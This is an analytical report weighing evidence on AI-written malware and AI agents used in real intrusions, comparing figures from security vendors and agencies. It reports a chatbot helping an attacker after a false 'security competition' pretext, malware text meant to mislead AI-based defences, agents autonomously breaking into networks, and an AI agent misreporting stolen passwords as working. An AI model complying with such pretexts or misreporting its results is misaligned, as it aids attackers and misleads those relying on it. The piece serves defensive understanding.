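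An attack by an AI-enabled adversary is an attack by a group known to use AI, though the group may not have used AI in that particular attack. CrowdStrike (2026) was the first to blur its own figure, as Elastic was with its generic threats, when it shortened this to "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%" in the headline of its press release. Palmer's opening sentence does the same. Voice&Data's *CrowdStrike report warns of AI-driven threat surge* stays closer to the original, saying that adversaries "increased operations by 89%".

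A count like this can rise because analysts catch more groups using AI. For example, if a company knew of 9 such groups in 2024 and 17 in 2025, and each group carried out ten attacks a year, the total would rise 89%, from 90 to 170, although no group had become more active. If CrowdStrike followed the same groups in both years, the figure would mean that those groups attacked more often, but it wouldn't show that AI was the reason.

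The figure also doesn't measure malware. CrowdStrike reports in the same summary that 82% of its detections in 2025 were "malware-free", which leaves at most 18% for malware of any origin. Most of the examples Palmer relays involve deception. A campaign that CrowdStrike attributes to Chinese intelligence used AI to create believable consulting firms and approach former US government employees. A Russian criminal group used AI to improve the emails that led Ukrainian speakers to ClickFix pages. The malware example is LameHug, the infostealer that queries an LLM. CrowdStrike found that it showed no "meaningful increase in effectiveness or sophistication" over traditional malware.

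The *AI Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), from the threat intelligence company Cyble, lists nineteen groups that analysts have seen using AI in their campaigns, for purposes that range from writing lures to developing malware. Nineteen is best read as a minimum. The list covers state-backed groups from four countries as well as criminal groups. A group that used an LLM once for a phishing email could count the same as one that builds all its tools with one.

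### What investigators find after a break-in

Incident responders, whom companies call in during or after an attack, see what attackers did on a network. *Nowhere, man* (2026), the latest *Active Adversary Report* from the British security company Sophos, analyzes 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Sophos reports "a single verified and incontrovertible instance" of an attacker using generative AI in that year's workload, a deepfake video that someone received through social media. The victim reported it at once, so no investigation followed, and it may not be among the 661 cases.

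A single reported case doesn't show that AI-written malware is rare, because investigators who require proof would report almost no cases even if it were common. Sophos concludes that "enthusiasm is vastly outpacing evidence", but also writes that, apart from some deepfakes, it's nearly impossible to prove that AI wrote a phishing email. It's only a little easier to prove that AI wrote malware.

The attackers' tools are better evidence, because investigators can observe them without having to guess who wrote them. Only five of the 30 tools that Sophos saw most often differed from the year before. The most used was Impacket, a freely available toolkit that attackers have relied on for years. If LLMs had given many criminals their own custom programs, one might expect the list to change more. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a program written by an LLM for a single attack would never make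 a list of the most common tools. The total number of different tools did grow by 8%.

Sophos's figures also suggest why attackers might not have needed AI-written malware. Stolen passwords, guessed passwords, phishing and other identity problems were the root cause in 67% of cases, and someone who can log in as an employee has less use for a new loader. Sophos asks why attackers should bother with AI when their old methods still work so well.

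Sophos, like every other vendor, sees only its own clients. Of the organisations in its data, 84% had fewer than 1,000 employees, so the state-backed groups in CrowdStrike's and Cyble's reports probably appear less often. Sophos is unusually careful about how its mix of clients affects its figures. When it recorded a fourfold rise in attempts to take over business email accounts, it suggested that the rise came from a new service that let customers hire its investigators by the hour, rather than from an increase in attacks.

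Separately from its study of samples, Unit 42 publishes a yearly report on its investigations, and the 2026 edition covers more than 750 incidents in 50 countries. Milburn (2026) relays in *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026* that the time attackers take to steal data had fallen from five hours to about 72 minutes, and that AI "may be contributing". Like Elastic's conclusion, the link to AI is inferred from a trend, and attackers could also have become faster through practice or better scripts. Sophos also found that attackers had become faster, but doesn't attribute this to AI. They went after Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on many company networks, a median of 3.4 hours after getting in, which Sophos describes as 70% faster than the year before.

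Sophos's scepticism is about 2025. It predicts that AI will bring "orders of magnitude" more malware, though not necessarily better malware. IT-Online quotes John Shier of Sophos as saying that AI is "adding scale and noise but not yet replacing attackers". This is close to Elastic's description of crude but numerous loaders. The two companies differ mainly on whether the large increase had already begun.

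### Judgements without a count

Some of the strongest claims about AI-written malware are made without numbers. In August 2026 the Russian security company Kaspersky presented its findings on cyber threats in the Middle East, Turkey and Africa. Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026) reports Kaspersky's view that LLMs are "capable of generating substantial portions of malicious software". In the line under the headline, however, Gadget writes that LLMs "are generating" those portions. Kaspersky's statement is about what LLMs can do, and it doesn't show that they have written much of the malware in circulation.

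Kaspersky cites two real cases. One is RevengeHotels, a 2025 campaign in which attackers used LLMs to write parts of the code that infected computers and downloaded further malware. The other is FunkSec, which also accounts for eight of McBroom's 12 files. The same ransomware is therefore used as evidence that AI-written malware exists and that it's rare. Both uses are fair, because one example is enough to show the first, and a count of one family suggests the second, at least among the files anyone has identified. Kaspersky also gave figures from customers' computers for the first half of 2026, such as 5.7 million blocked web attacks in South Africa, but these cover all web attacks and don't separate out those involving AI.

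ENISA writes in its September 2026 report that 2025 saw the "continued integration" of AI into malicious activity by criminals, state-backed groups and people who spread disinformation. Its executive summary gives percentages for DDoS attacks, phishing, the exploitation of software flaws and much else, but none for AI-written malware. The year before, ENISA did quote one AI figure, that "reportedly" over 80% of phishing emails between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI to some extent. The passage, reproduced in Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report*, mentions malware development only as another purpose for which attackers use AI.

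ENISA has since used stronger language. In November 2026, Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reported ENISA's warning that AI was also shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw. In April, CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions, had written that attackers "increasingly turned to artificial intelligence" in 2025. Neither statement includes a figure for AI-written malware.

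Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (April 2026) treats AI as a normal part of attackers' work, describing its use as "embedded, not emerging". Microsoft says that AI helps attackers "vibe code malware", which means describing a program to an LLM and accepting the code it returns. To show the scale of the problem, Microsoft adds that nearly 25% of the activity it observes affects the United States, but that figure shows where the victims are and doesn't measure AI use. In its *Digital Defense Report* for July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft writes that AI is "actively altering how threats are developed", which is also a judgement about methods, not a measure of how much malware AI has written.

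Microsoft's view still deserves some weight. Its products run on a huge number of computers, and its judgement covers the first half of 2026, when coding agents were much better than in the months McBroom studied. But outsiders can't check that judgement, and "embedded" could describe attackers who use LLMs mostly for research and emails.

Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) found that attackers who spread malware in the first half of the year kept using well-known techniques "rather than novel capabilities", though it mentions "early AI-assisted workflows" in connection with phone malware. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), a survey of research published around the Black Hat security conference that August, came to a similar conclusion. These findings are consistent with either a little or a lot of AI-written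 malware, because an LLM trained on existing code will tend to produce malware that works like existing malware.

### Why the figures don't contradict each other

| Source | What it counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBroom | Samples already linked to AI | December 2024 to June 2025 (endpoints) | 12 of 405 reached customers' computers |
| CrowdStrike | Attacks by groups that use AI | 2025 compared with 2024 | Up 89%, from an unstated base |
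| Cyble | Attacker groups | Published in 2026 | 19 seen using AI |
| Sophos | Incidents | November 2024 to October 2025 | 661 cases analysed; one proven use of AI in the year's workload, a deepfake |
| Milburn, on Unit 42 | Incidents | Published in February 2026 | More than 750 incidents; AI "may be contributing" to faster theft |
| Gadget, on Kaspersky | No count of AI-written malware | Statement of August 2026 | Two campaigns with partly AI-written malware |
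| ENISA | Incidents of all kinds in the EU | 2025 | AI use continued; no share for malware in the summary |
| Microsoft | Signals and blocked files of all kinds | July 2025 to June 2026 | AI is changing how attackers develop threats |

Correct answers to this question can differ widely, as a hypothetical case shows. A criminal group attacks 100 companies in a year. An LLM writes all its phishing emails. In 90 of the attacks, the group logs in with stolen passwords and uses no malware. In the other ten, it uses the same LLM-written loader file to install a rented infostealer.

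An analyst using CrowdStrike's method would count 100 attacks by an AI-enabled adversary. Cyble's method would give one group. McBroom's would give one file, but only if someone had noticed that AI wrote the loader and one of the ten victims was a Palo Alto Networks customer. Sophos's investigators would probably record no proven use of AI, even if they had handled all 100 cases. None of the four methods would give the actual number of attacks with AI-written malware, which was ten.

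The figures also can't be combined. CrowdStrike's 89% is not the growth rate of McBroom's 12 files, and Cyble's figure of nineteen groups doesn't mean that all nineteen use AI-written malware. The January 2026 story about Elastic's report was based on a mistake of this kind.

### Which findings run against the source's interest

Apart from ENISA and CERT-EU, every organisation in this comparison sells security products or services, and a frightening new threat helps to sell them. CrowdStrike's head of counter-adversary operations, Adam Meyers, told reporters that "this is an AI arms race" in which security teams must be faster than the attackers. In *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity*, its press release for the incident report, Palo Alto Networks puts AI first in the headline and then recommends AI and automation to customers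 as part of the remedy. This commercial motive is a reason to look harder at a figure with no base, such as the 89%, though it doesn't make the claim false.

Some findings are more credible because they come from companies with a commercial reason to say the opposite. Palo Alto Networks gains little from telling customers that most AI malware consists of demonstrations and tests, but that was McBroom's central result. In an earlier analysis, Unit 42 also wrote that AI-enabled campaigns "appear louder or more visible in media coverage" than they really are, and that it had seen no meaningful shift in attackers' capabilities. CrowdStrike likewise said that LameHug was no more effective than ordinary malware.

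Reassuring findings can have commercial value too. McBroom's study presents the threat to customers as small and reports that the company's products stopped all of it, which advertises those products. Sophos follows its sceptical findings with advice to invest in identity protection, good records and a quick response, and it sells services for detecting and responding to attacks. But Sophos gave up an easy selling point by claiming that AI changed little in 2025. Its analysis of attackers' tools can also be judged separately from that advice, and it has published a version of the underlying data for others to check.

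The public bodies have nothing to sell, but they aren't fully independent of the vendors. ENISA writes "reportedly" before the 80% figure for phishing emails, which shows that the figure came from someone else. When a public agency repeats a company's estimate, readers may mistake it for a second, neutral measurement.

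## How do attackers use AI while an attack is under way?

A count of AI-written files covers only the work attackers do before an attack. During an attack, they can use malware that gets instructions from a model or have an AI agent carry out the break-in, and neither requires an AI-written program. Most of the cases below are from 2026. They can't have contributed to the 15.5% or the 32.5%, because Elastic's data end in July 2025, but they affect what a count like Elastic's would show today.

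### Malware that calls a model

Some malware sends an LLM a written request from the victim's computer and runs the commands or code that come back. The request may be for commands that gather documents, code that fetches the next stage of the infection, or a new version of the malware.

This can help an attacker because signatures can't match instructions that aren't in the file. But the malware usually depends on someone else's service. It needs a connection and a valid key, and it stops getting instructions if the AI company closes the account or the victim's network blocks the service. The requests can also reveal the malware, at least on a machine that has no other reason to contact an AI company. Nobody is there to correct mistakes in the replies, either.

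In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described five malware families with "novel AI capabilities". Google classed three as used in real operations and two as experimental.

| Malware | What the AI part does | Google's classification |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | A model supplies commands for collecting documents and system details | Used in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already on the victim's computer search for passwords and keys | Used in operations |
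| FRUITSHELL | Text inside the malware is meant to mislead AI-based security products | Used in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini is meant to rewrite the malware's code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | A model writes scripts that search, copy and encrypt files | Experimental |

Google doesn't describe FRUITSHELL as calling a model, so only two of the five families both called a model and appeared in real operations. Only PROMPTFLUX was designed to rewrite itself, but the summary line of Geller's (2025) news article, *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*, refers to at least five families that "use AI to reinvent themselves and hide from defenders".

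PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in early June 2025, was also far from ready. In one version, the author had switched off the function that replaces the program's old code with new code. Another version was supposed to request a complete rewrite every hour. Google concluded from the samples that the program was still in development or testing and couldn't compromise a victim's device or network. Because PROMPTFLUX relied on Google's own model, Google could disable the accounts and other resources behind it.

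The evidence for PROMPTSTEAL, Google's name for the infostealer LameHug, is much stronger. Google Threat Intelligence Group identified the Russian group APT28 using it against Ukraine in June 2025, and says this was the first time it had seen malware query an LLM in a live operation. The program poses as an image generator. While the user makes pictures, it queries an LLM hosted on Hugging Face for commands to collect files, then sends the files to the attackers. Google states as fact that APT28 used the malware, but says only that the keys used to access Hugging Face were "likely" stolen. It doesn't say how many victims there were.

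A malware developer could have written PROMPTSTEAL's commands into the file, since malware collected documents long before LLMs existed. This fits CrowdStrike's finding that PROMPTSTEAL was no more effective than traditional malware.

Unlike the others, QUIETVAULT does not depend on the attacker having an AI account. It steals developers' access keys, then uses AI tools the victim has already installed to look for more secrets. Requests from those tools may also look like the victim's normal work.

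In February 2026, Google reported another family, HONESTCUE, which prompts Gemini for code that downloads and runs further malware. Google again described this as an experiment.

### Asking a chatbot during a break-in

Attackers can also get help from a model without connecting it to anything. In the same November 2025 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a China-linked attacker who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into. Gemini declined, but gave useful answers after the attacker claimed to be taking part in a security competition. Another suspected China-linked attacker used Gemini for help with cloud systems that were apparently unfamiliar to them.

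The evidence for these conversations is good because it comes from Google's own service. Their effect on the attacks is harder to judge, because a person still had to carry out each step and might have found the same advice in a manual.

### Agents that write and launch exploits

With an agent, attackers don't have to carry out each step themselves. Many of the agents they use come from penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its systems. Testers have built frameworks that connect an LLM to their usual tools, and several are freely available. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that such frameworks can link finding targets, testing for weaknesses and the steps that follow, so misuse takes less skill.

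In September 2026, Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline in use against real targets. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, explains that Google had since found a framework called exploit_agent on a server left exposed to the internet. The framework was connected to several LLMs, some of them commercial and others run locally.

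The framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after each security patch. A patch changes the faulty code, so the difference can show where the flaw was. The framework then writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, and runs it automatically. The exploit can work against any site whose owner hasn't installed the patch. Google thinks attackers may find this more efficient than searching for unknown flaws, because the patch limits how much code the model has to examine.

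The same server held stolen data, so the operator was clearly attacking real organisations. But it also held scripts for guessing passwords and installing web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. Some or all of the stolen data may have been obtained with those scripts rather than with exploit_agent. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that a Russian comment in the framework's settings described it as a "pilot".

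Google's data suggest that the operator was interested in French websites connected with media, entertainment and education, but neither Riley nor Markovic says how many victims there were. Google's phrase "without a human in the loop" applies to finding and exploiting the flaw. A person still built the framework, connected it to the models and started it.

A case involving PaperCut, a maker of print management software, may show how quickly this kind of work can be done. Attackers exploited two flaws in its servers in late August. Riley reports that security researchers then used LLMs to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Four days after the disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations and probably used LLM-written exploits. The researchers' success shows only that the attackers had enough time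 to produce exploits this way.

Many LLM-written exploits fail. Markovic reports that Google told defenders to expect a large number of exploits "that are claimed to work but don't". Google also counted 22 exploits for previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. AI may have contributed to that rise, but the count alone doesn't show that it did, for the same reason that Elastic's trend in generic threats doesn't.

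Google has a broader view of these attacks than a company that sees only its customers' computers. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combined investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response company, with activity on Gemini and Google's own research. But much of the November evidence comes from a server that its operator failed to protect, so it over-represents careless attackers, as do the prompt logs from attackers' machines.

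### The Cairn campaign

Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), published on 12 November, describes attackers who used a modified version of the free framework Cairn. According to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), the attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and Unit 42 found unauthorised access or data retrieval at 10 of them.

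That is at most a little over half of the known targets. It doesn't mean that 10 of the 25 operations succeeded, because Unit 42 couldn't match every operation to a target, and several operations may have targeted the same organisation.

The work was only partly "autonomous", the word used in the title. The operators chose the targets and goals, sometimes gave Cairn research they had already done, and could step in at any time. Cairn carried out the tasks, which took from about 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. It ran on Zhipu's GLM 5.2 in 13 operations and on versions of DeepSeek V4 in the other 12.

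The damage varied. Unit 42 found unauthorised administrator accounts on a semiconductor company's production system. The attackers overwrote a document file for a live ballot at an industry standards organisation. Cairn's logs also recorded access to more than a million member records at a US teachers' union, along with about 31,000 contacts and scrambled staff passwords. Unit 42 didn't establish that the attackers had copied every record they reached.

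Logs like these are direct evidence of what an agent did, but an agent's report of its own success isn't always right. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The unauthorised accounts at the semiconductor company are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the agent's report.

The attackers got in through weak or default passwords, faulty login checks and cloud services open to the internet, none of which required new techniques. Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the campaign was intelligence collection connected to China, based on the Chinese-language instructions, the Chinese models and the choice of targets. EconoTimes adds that the evidence doesn't confirm that the Chinese government was involved. Unit 42 thinks one person or a small group probably ran the whole campaign, which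 would make the number of targets remarkable.

Google also saw an attacker use Cairn in an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. That intrusion may or may not belong to the same campaign, so it can't be reliably added to Unit 42's total.

### What the agents did in ten other campaigns

On 24 November, Dekel and Fakterman of Unit 42 described a different set of attacks. Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* that Unit 42 tracked more than 10 campaigns between July and September against targets in government, logistics, hospitality, manufacturing, agriculture and education. Faisal does not give the total number of victims.

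In every campaign, human attackers first planted a web shell through a vulnerable web application and then brought in an AI agent. They set the objective and made the important choices, such as telling the agent to target a payment system. The agent explored the network, collected passwords, tried to gain administrator rights and moved to other machines.

In one attack, the agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands. Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000. Unit 42 measured a median gap between commands of 23.9 seconds while a person was in control and 1.4 seconds after the agent took over.

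How an attacker reacts to failure is better evidence of an AI agent than speed is. An ordinary script can also run hundreds of commands without a pause, but it can get around an obstacle only if its author foresaw it. One agent tried five different ways of gaining administrator rights after its earlier attempts had failed. Another, at a US hospitality and gaming company, found one route to the company's cloud credentials blocked and obtained them by a newer one. It then looked through 20 cloud services and went straight for payment and financial data.

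The agents also organised their commands under headings in every campaign, and in more than half, their scripts contained notes explaining what they were doing and why. Analysts look for the same kind of tidy comments in AI-written malware, but here the timing and the changes of approach also point to AI, so the evidence of AI use is stronger than it would be from style alone.

The agents worked noisily. On one Windows server, an agent began planting web shells within two minutes and put them in more than 40 places over the next 26 minutes. A human intruder trying to stay unnoticed would hardly need so many. Markovic quotes a similar finding from Google that agent frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity", though Google expects them to become quieter.

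### How fast, and how common?

Several other accounts emphasise the speed of attacks. CyberInsider reports from Google's September tracker that a financially motivated attacker, after compromising an organisation's cloud infrastructure, used several agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. Muncaster (2026), in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, reports the security company Sygnia's finding that AI let a lone attacker finish in 72 hours an attack that would otherwise have taken weeks. The 72 hours can come from records, but the "weeks" must be an estimate, because nobody carried out the same attack without AI.

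In another Unit 42 case, attackers breached a company's network in under 10 hours. During ransom negotiations, they claimed to have used advanced models and specialised agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*. They had good reason to exaggerate, but Unit 42 also found traces that support the claim, including signs of several agents working in parallel and files for passing information between sessions. The attack used more than 50 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, none of them especially new.

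The security company Acronis documented a case it calls BOSSAI, in which one operator connected more than 10 models to attack tools and assigned them work through the messaging apps WeChat and LINE. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) links the operation to Thai universities, to Taiwanese government systems and emergency services, and to the collection of phone data in Mexico. Some of the tools could act without the operator's approval. Pogorelec doesn't say how many of these organisations the operator got into.

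None of these cases shows how common such attacks are. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, as saying that attackers all use AI "in some capacity". In IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, an interviewee named Piazza reminds companies that AI attacks are still rare. Both can be right, because an attacker who translates a phishing email with a chatbot uses AI in some capacity, but few people would call the result an AI attack.

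### 8,427 ARTEX consoles

ARTEX is the newest of the well-known frameworks and has drawn the most attention. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes intrusions by attackers who use ARTEX and similar frameworks. Markovic reports that the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, technology, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. These include all three sectors from the January 2026 story, which appeared seven months before the earliest use mentioned in the FBI's warning.

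The developer removed ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October 2026, but copies were already circulating, and an English translation appeared the same day. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 consoles, the web pages from which users control the framework, on the open internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the removal. The article links to Intezer, a company that sells security software, as the source of the count.

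A console shows that somebody installed ARTEX, but not that they used it to attack anyone, and many of the consoles belong to researchers and authorised testers. The total is also a count of internet addresses, not users. The median console stayed reachable for eight days, and someone who moved to a new address every eight days from 8 October to 24 November would be counted about six times.

The count could also miss users, since a careful attacker can keep a console off the open internet. It is still good evidence that installations grew quickly, from fewer than 10 new consoles a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 after the removal. The publicity about ARTEX probably attracted many curious people as well as attackers, and the count doesn't distinguish between them.

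### What Elastic's method would register

How much of this activity would appear among Elastic's signature matches and behaviour alerts depends on where it takes place:

| Activity | Signature matches | Behaviour alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Malware that calls a model | Yes, if a rule matches the file | Yes, if what it does on the machine triggers a rule |
| A web shell that an agent plants | Yes, if a rule matches it | Yes, if its use triggers a rule |
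| An agent's commands on a victim's computer | Usually no | Yes, if they look suspicious |
| An exploit that a model writes on the attacker's server | No | Only when it causes suspicious activity on a victim's machine |
| An ARTEX console | No | No |
| An attacker's conversation with a chatbot | No | No |

PROMPTSTEAL could therefore appear in the malware figures as an infostealer, a trojan or a generic threat, depending on the rule. The 575 or more malicious add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw that Pogorelec describes would also count, because they installed ordinary trojans, infostealers and cryptominers. ARTEX would not appear in the figures, because it runs on the attacker's server and, as The Hacker News points out, leaves no ARTEX program on the victim's machine.

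An alert doesn't record whether a model or a person chose the command. But an AI agent that tries five ways of gaining administrator rights may set off five alerts where a skilled person would set off one, so behaviour alerts could rise sharply without any increase in the number of attacks.

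## Does AI-written malware get past existing defences?

AI-written malware often gets past signatures, at least until analysts have seen a copy. Behavioural detection works better, but it fails too. In *BypassGym*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build loaders and run them on computers with well-known security products installed. The product didn't stop the loader in 71 of 90 runs.

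### One rewritten file

Suppose the criminals behind Alice's fake Notepad++ installer have used the same infostealer for months, and a signature detects it by matching two pieces of text in the file. They then have an LLM rewrite the program, which removes both pieces of text. The signature no longer matches, so a scanner that relies on it lets Alice's download through.

When Alice runs the installer, the new version still has to open the file where her browser stores her passwords and send the contents to a server. A behaviour rule that detects unfamiliar programs reading that file raises an alert, as it would have for the old version.

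By then the program is already running. If the security product only raises an alert, the passwords may be stolen before anyone reads it. If the product blocks the program automatically, it will sometimes also block legitimate software, such as a backup tool that copies the same file.

The rewrite also helps the criminals only until an analyst obtains the new version and writes a signature for it, after which they need another version. Malware authors were making such variants with automatic tools long before LLMs, so AI mainly changes the price and the skill required. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) paid between $0.41 and $0.73 for each working variant of a data-stealing program.

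A break-in on 3 June 2026 shows the same contrast. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) relays the security company Huntress's account of an attacker who logged in with stolen credentials and ran a script titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED". The script, which Huntress judged to be AI-written, listed the network's users, groups and computers. No signature could have been written in advance for a script made for a single attack, but an account that suddenly lists everything on the network is behaving unusually, whoever wrote the script.

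### Tests with file scanners

Researchers have been testing LLM-made malware variants for several years. The 2025 survey *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* describes two early experiments.

In 2023, researchers used GPT-3 to make 4,820 working malware variants, and some of them evaded most antivirus engines. In a later experiment with GPT-3.5, only 211 variants compiled into working programs, and the antivirus products were more likely to catch ransomware by its behaviour.

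Newer models produce working code more reliably, but the results still vary widely. *LLMalMorph* (2025) had an LLM rewrite ten Windows malware programs into 618 variants and submitted them to VirusTotal. Detection fell by 31% for a simple program and by 10% to 15% for three more complex ones. With a 10% to 15% drop, 43 to 45 engines would still detect a program that 50 had detected before. A person also had to fix code that didn't compile. In the four programs that the researchers checked, up to a third of the variants that evaded detection no longer worked properly.

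*SecRL-Prune* (2026) reports a much larger drop. After a single function in a malicious Python program was rewritten by AI, the number of VirusTotal engines that flagged the program fell from 28 of 63 to 12 with one model and to 9 with another. The experiment covered only three programs, too few to show how often such drops happen.

In *MalGEN*, Saha and Shukla (2025) had small LLMs write malware from descriptions instead of rewriting existing programs. Of the 977 samples, 45.71% set off none of VirusTotal's engines. The study had no comparison group of new human-written malware. Such malware would also match few existing signatures, so the figure reflects how new the files were at least as much as the fact that LLMs wrote them.

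Newly generated code can still contain patterns found in earlier code. Hortea and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 200 variants of a program and told it to make half of them different from earlier ones. The code varied widely, but they found that one signature could match every variant because the parts connecting the program's modules stayed the same. They chose that signature after seeing all the variants, and their design required some of the fixed parts, so real malware may be harder to match.

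VirusTotal's engines mostly examine files without running them, while the same companies' installed products also watch behaviour. A drop in VirusTotal detections therefore overstates how much better a variant would evade detection on a computer running those products. Rewriting malware tends to leave its behaviour unchanged. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) found that LLM-written scripts often looked quite different from the real malware they imitated but still did the same harmful things.

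### Tests on running computers

Yuan and colleagues tested products from Microsoft, Kaspersky, Elastic, Trend Micro, Sophos and Bitdefender. They first ran three standard attack programs unchanged, and the products stopped them in 15 of 18 tests. Five lightweight AI models then had up to ten rounds to get each program past each product. The models got past Bitdefender's product in 5 of 15 runs. Elastic's product had stopped all three unchanged programs, but four of the five models got past it in all 12 of their runs.

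This is the best evidence that recommending behavioural detection isn't enough, since these products use it. But the test counted as a success for the agent any program that a product didn't stop, even if the product raised an alert. The program also had to keep running for only about 80 seconds and complete a few simple tasks, such as transferring a file. It didn't steal passwords or encrypt anything, so the products had fewer chances to detect it than they would in a full attack. And the researchers gave the agents a collection of known techniques, which a beginner with a chatbot wouldn't have.

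*Mutate to Bypass* (2026) tested products from seven vendors and reported similar success rates of 90% against Windows Defender and 86.7% against Trend Micro. The researchers sent samples to all seven vendors, and by the time of writing two had confirmed adding the samples to their detection.

A year earlier, the figure in the news was 8%, which Gridinsoft's *AI-Generated Malware Bypasses Microsoft Defender 8% of the Time* took from research presented at the Black Hat conference in 2025. Part of the increase may come from how researchers count successes. If each file has an 8% chance of getting through and an attacker can try ten, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. This can't explain the whole increase, because the agent succeeded in its first round in at least nine of the 15 BypassGym runs against Microsoft's product.

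Products do much better against the malware people ordinarily encounter. In AVLab's *Recent Results in January 2026* (2026), Elastic's product blocked all 395 samples, about 366 before they ran and 29 while running. At least one competitor also scored 100%, so the test was probably too easy to separate good products from very good ones. KAIST CSRC's *is antivirus software actually getting better* (2026), from a research centre at a South Korean university, found that nine antivirus products caught about 50% of malware at download in 2024 and over 70% in 2025. If the centre's samples were typical of the malware in circulation, a large influx of AI-written files that evaded detection should have lowered that rate.

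AVLab and KAIST measured protection against malware already in circulation, while Yuan and colleagues measured it against a program adapted to a particular product. Most of the criminals Elastic describes produce crude loaders in bulk, and those loaders would probably fare more like the samples in AVLab's test.

Behavioural detection can also lose accuracy when the behaviour is unfamiliar. Saha and Shukla trained seven simple classifiers on records of what programs did. The classifiers were 85% to 94% accurate on ordinary test data but only 65% to 78% on the LLM-made samples. Commercial products learn from far more data, so they may lose less accuracy. McBroom promises that existing behavioural detection stops AI-written code before it runs, but the evidence from customers' computers consists of 12 files, all of which Palo Alto Networks says it blocked.

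### More files mean more alerts

Malware can burden defenders even when their products catch all of it. Help Net Security points out that the crude new loaders create a "noise problem" because there are so many of them. Someone may still have to check where a blocked file came from and whether anything else got in with it.

In this invented example, a company has two analysts who can spend 12 hours a day between them on alerts, and each alert that needs a person takes 12 minutes:

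| Invented example | Before | After alerts triple |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share that needs a person | 5% | 5% |
| Alerts that need a person | 50 | 150 |
| Work required | 10 hours | 30 hours |
| Alerts left over at the end of the day | 0 | 90 |

The products are as accurate as before, but the analysts now have time to review only 60 of the 150 alerts. If one of the 150 comes from a real intruder and the analysts choose which to review at random, they have a 40% chance of seeing it that day. To keep up without hiring anyone, they would have to cut the share that needs human review from 5% to 2%.

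The share of alerts that need a person might fall by itself, since a crude loader that a product blocks at download needs less attention than a suspicious login. If only 0.5% of the 2,000 extra alerts needed a person, the analysts would have ten more to handle besides the original 50, and could just manage.

Software can do some of this work. *Trident* (2026) used an LLM to write detection rules from records of malware's behaviour. The rules caught 94.2% of malware but wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless files. When an LLM also reviewed unclear cases, the false alarm rate fell to 0.24%, while the detection rate fell slightly, to 93.6%.

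### Less time to react

A backlog of alerts matters more when attackers move quickly. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports Microsoft's finding that AI has shortened the work after a break-in, such as finding passwords, moving to other machines and copying data, from "days to minutes". At that speed, attackers can copy a company's data before anyone reads an alert left until the next morning.

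Coker gives no median or number of cases for this claim, which doesn't describe the typical attack. In its own digest of the report, Microsoft (2026) writes that the volume of AI-orchestrated attacks remains low and that people still direct most complex intrusions. Coker also quotes Microsoft as saying that none of these are "new attack methods".

Defenders also have less time before a break-in. Markovic (2026), in *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns*, reports that the median time from the discovery of a flaw in the wild to a working attack is well below 24 hours. Microsoft adds that the time from public disclosure to exploitation has shrunk to single-digit days, and it expects known but unpatched flaws to pile up for several years. A company that installs updates once a month would leave many of those flaws open for weeks, and neither signatures nor behaviour rules would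 close them.

### Which of Elastic's recommendations depend on AI?

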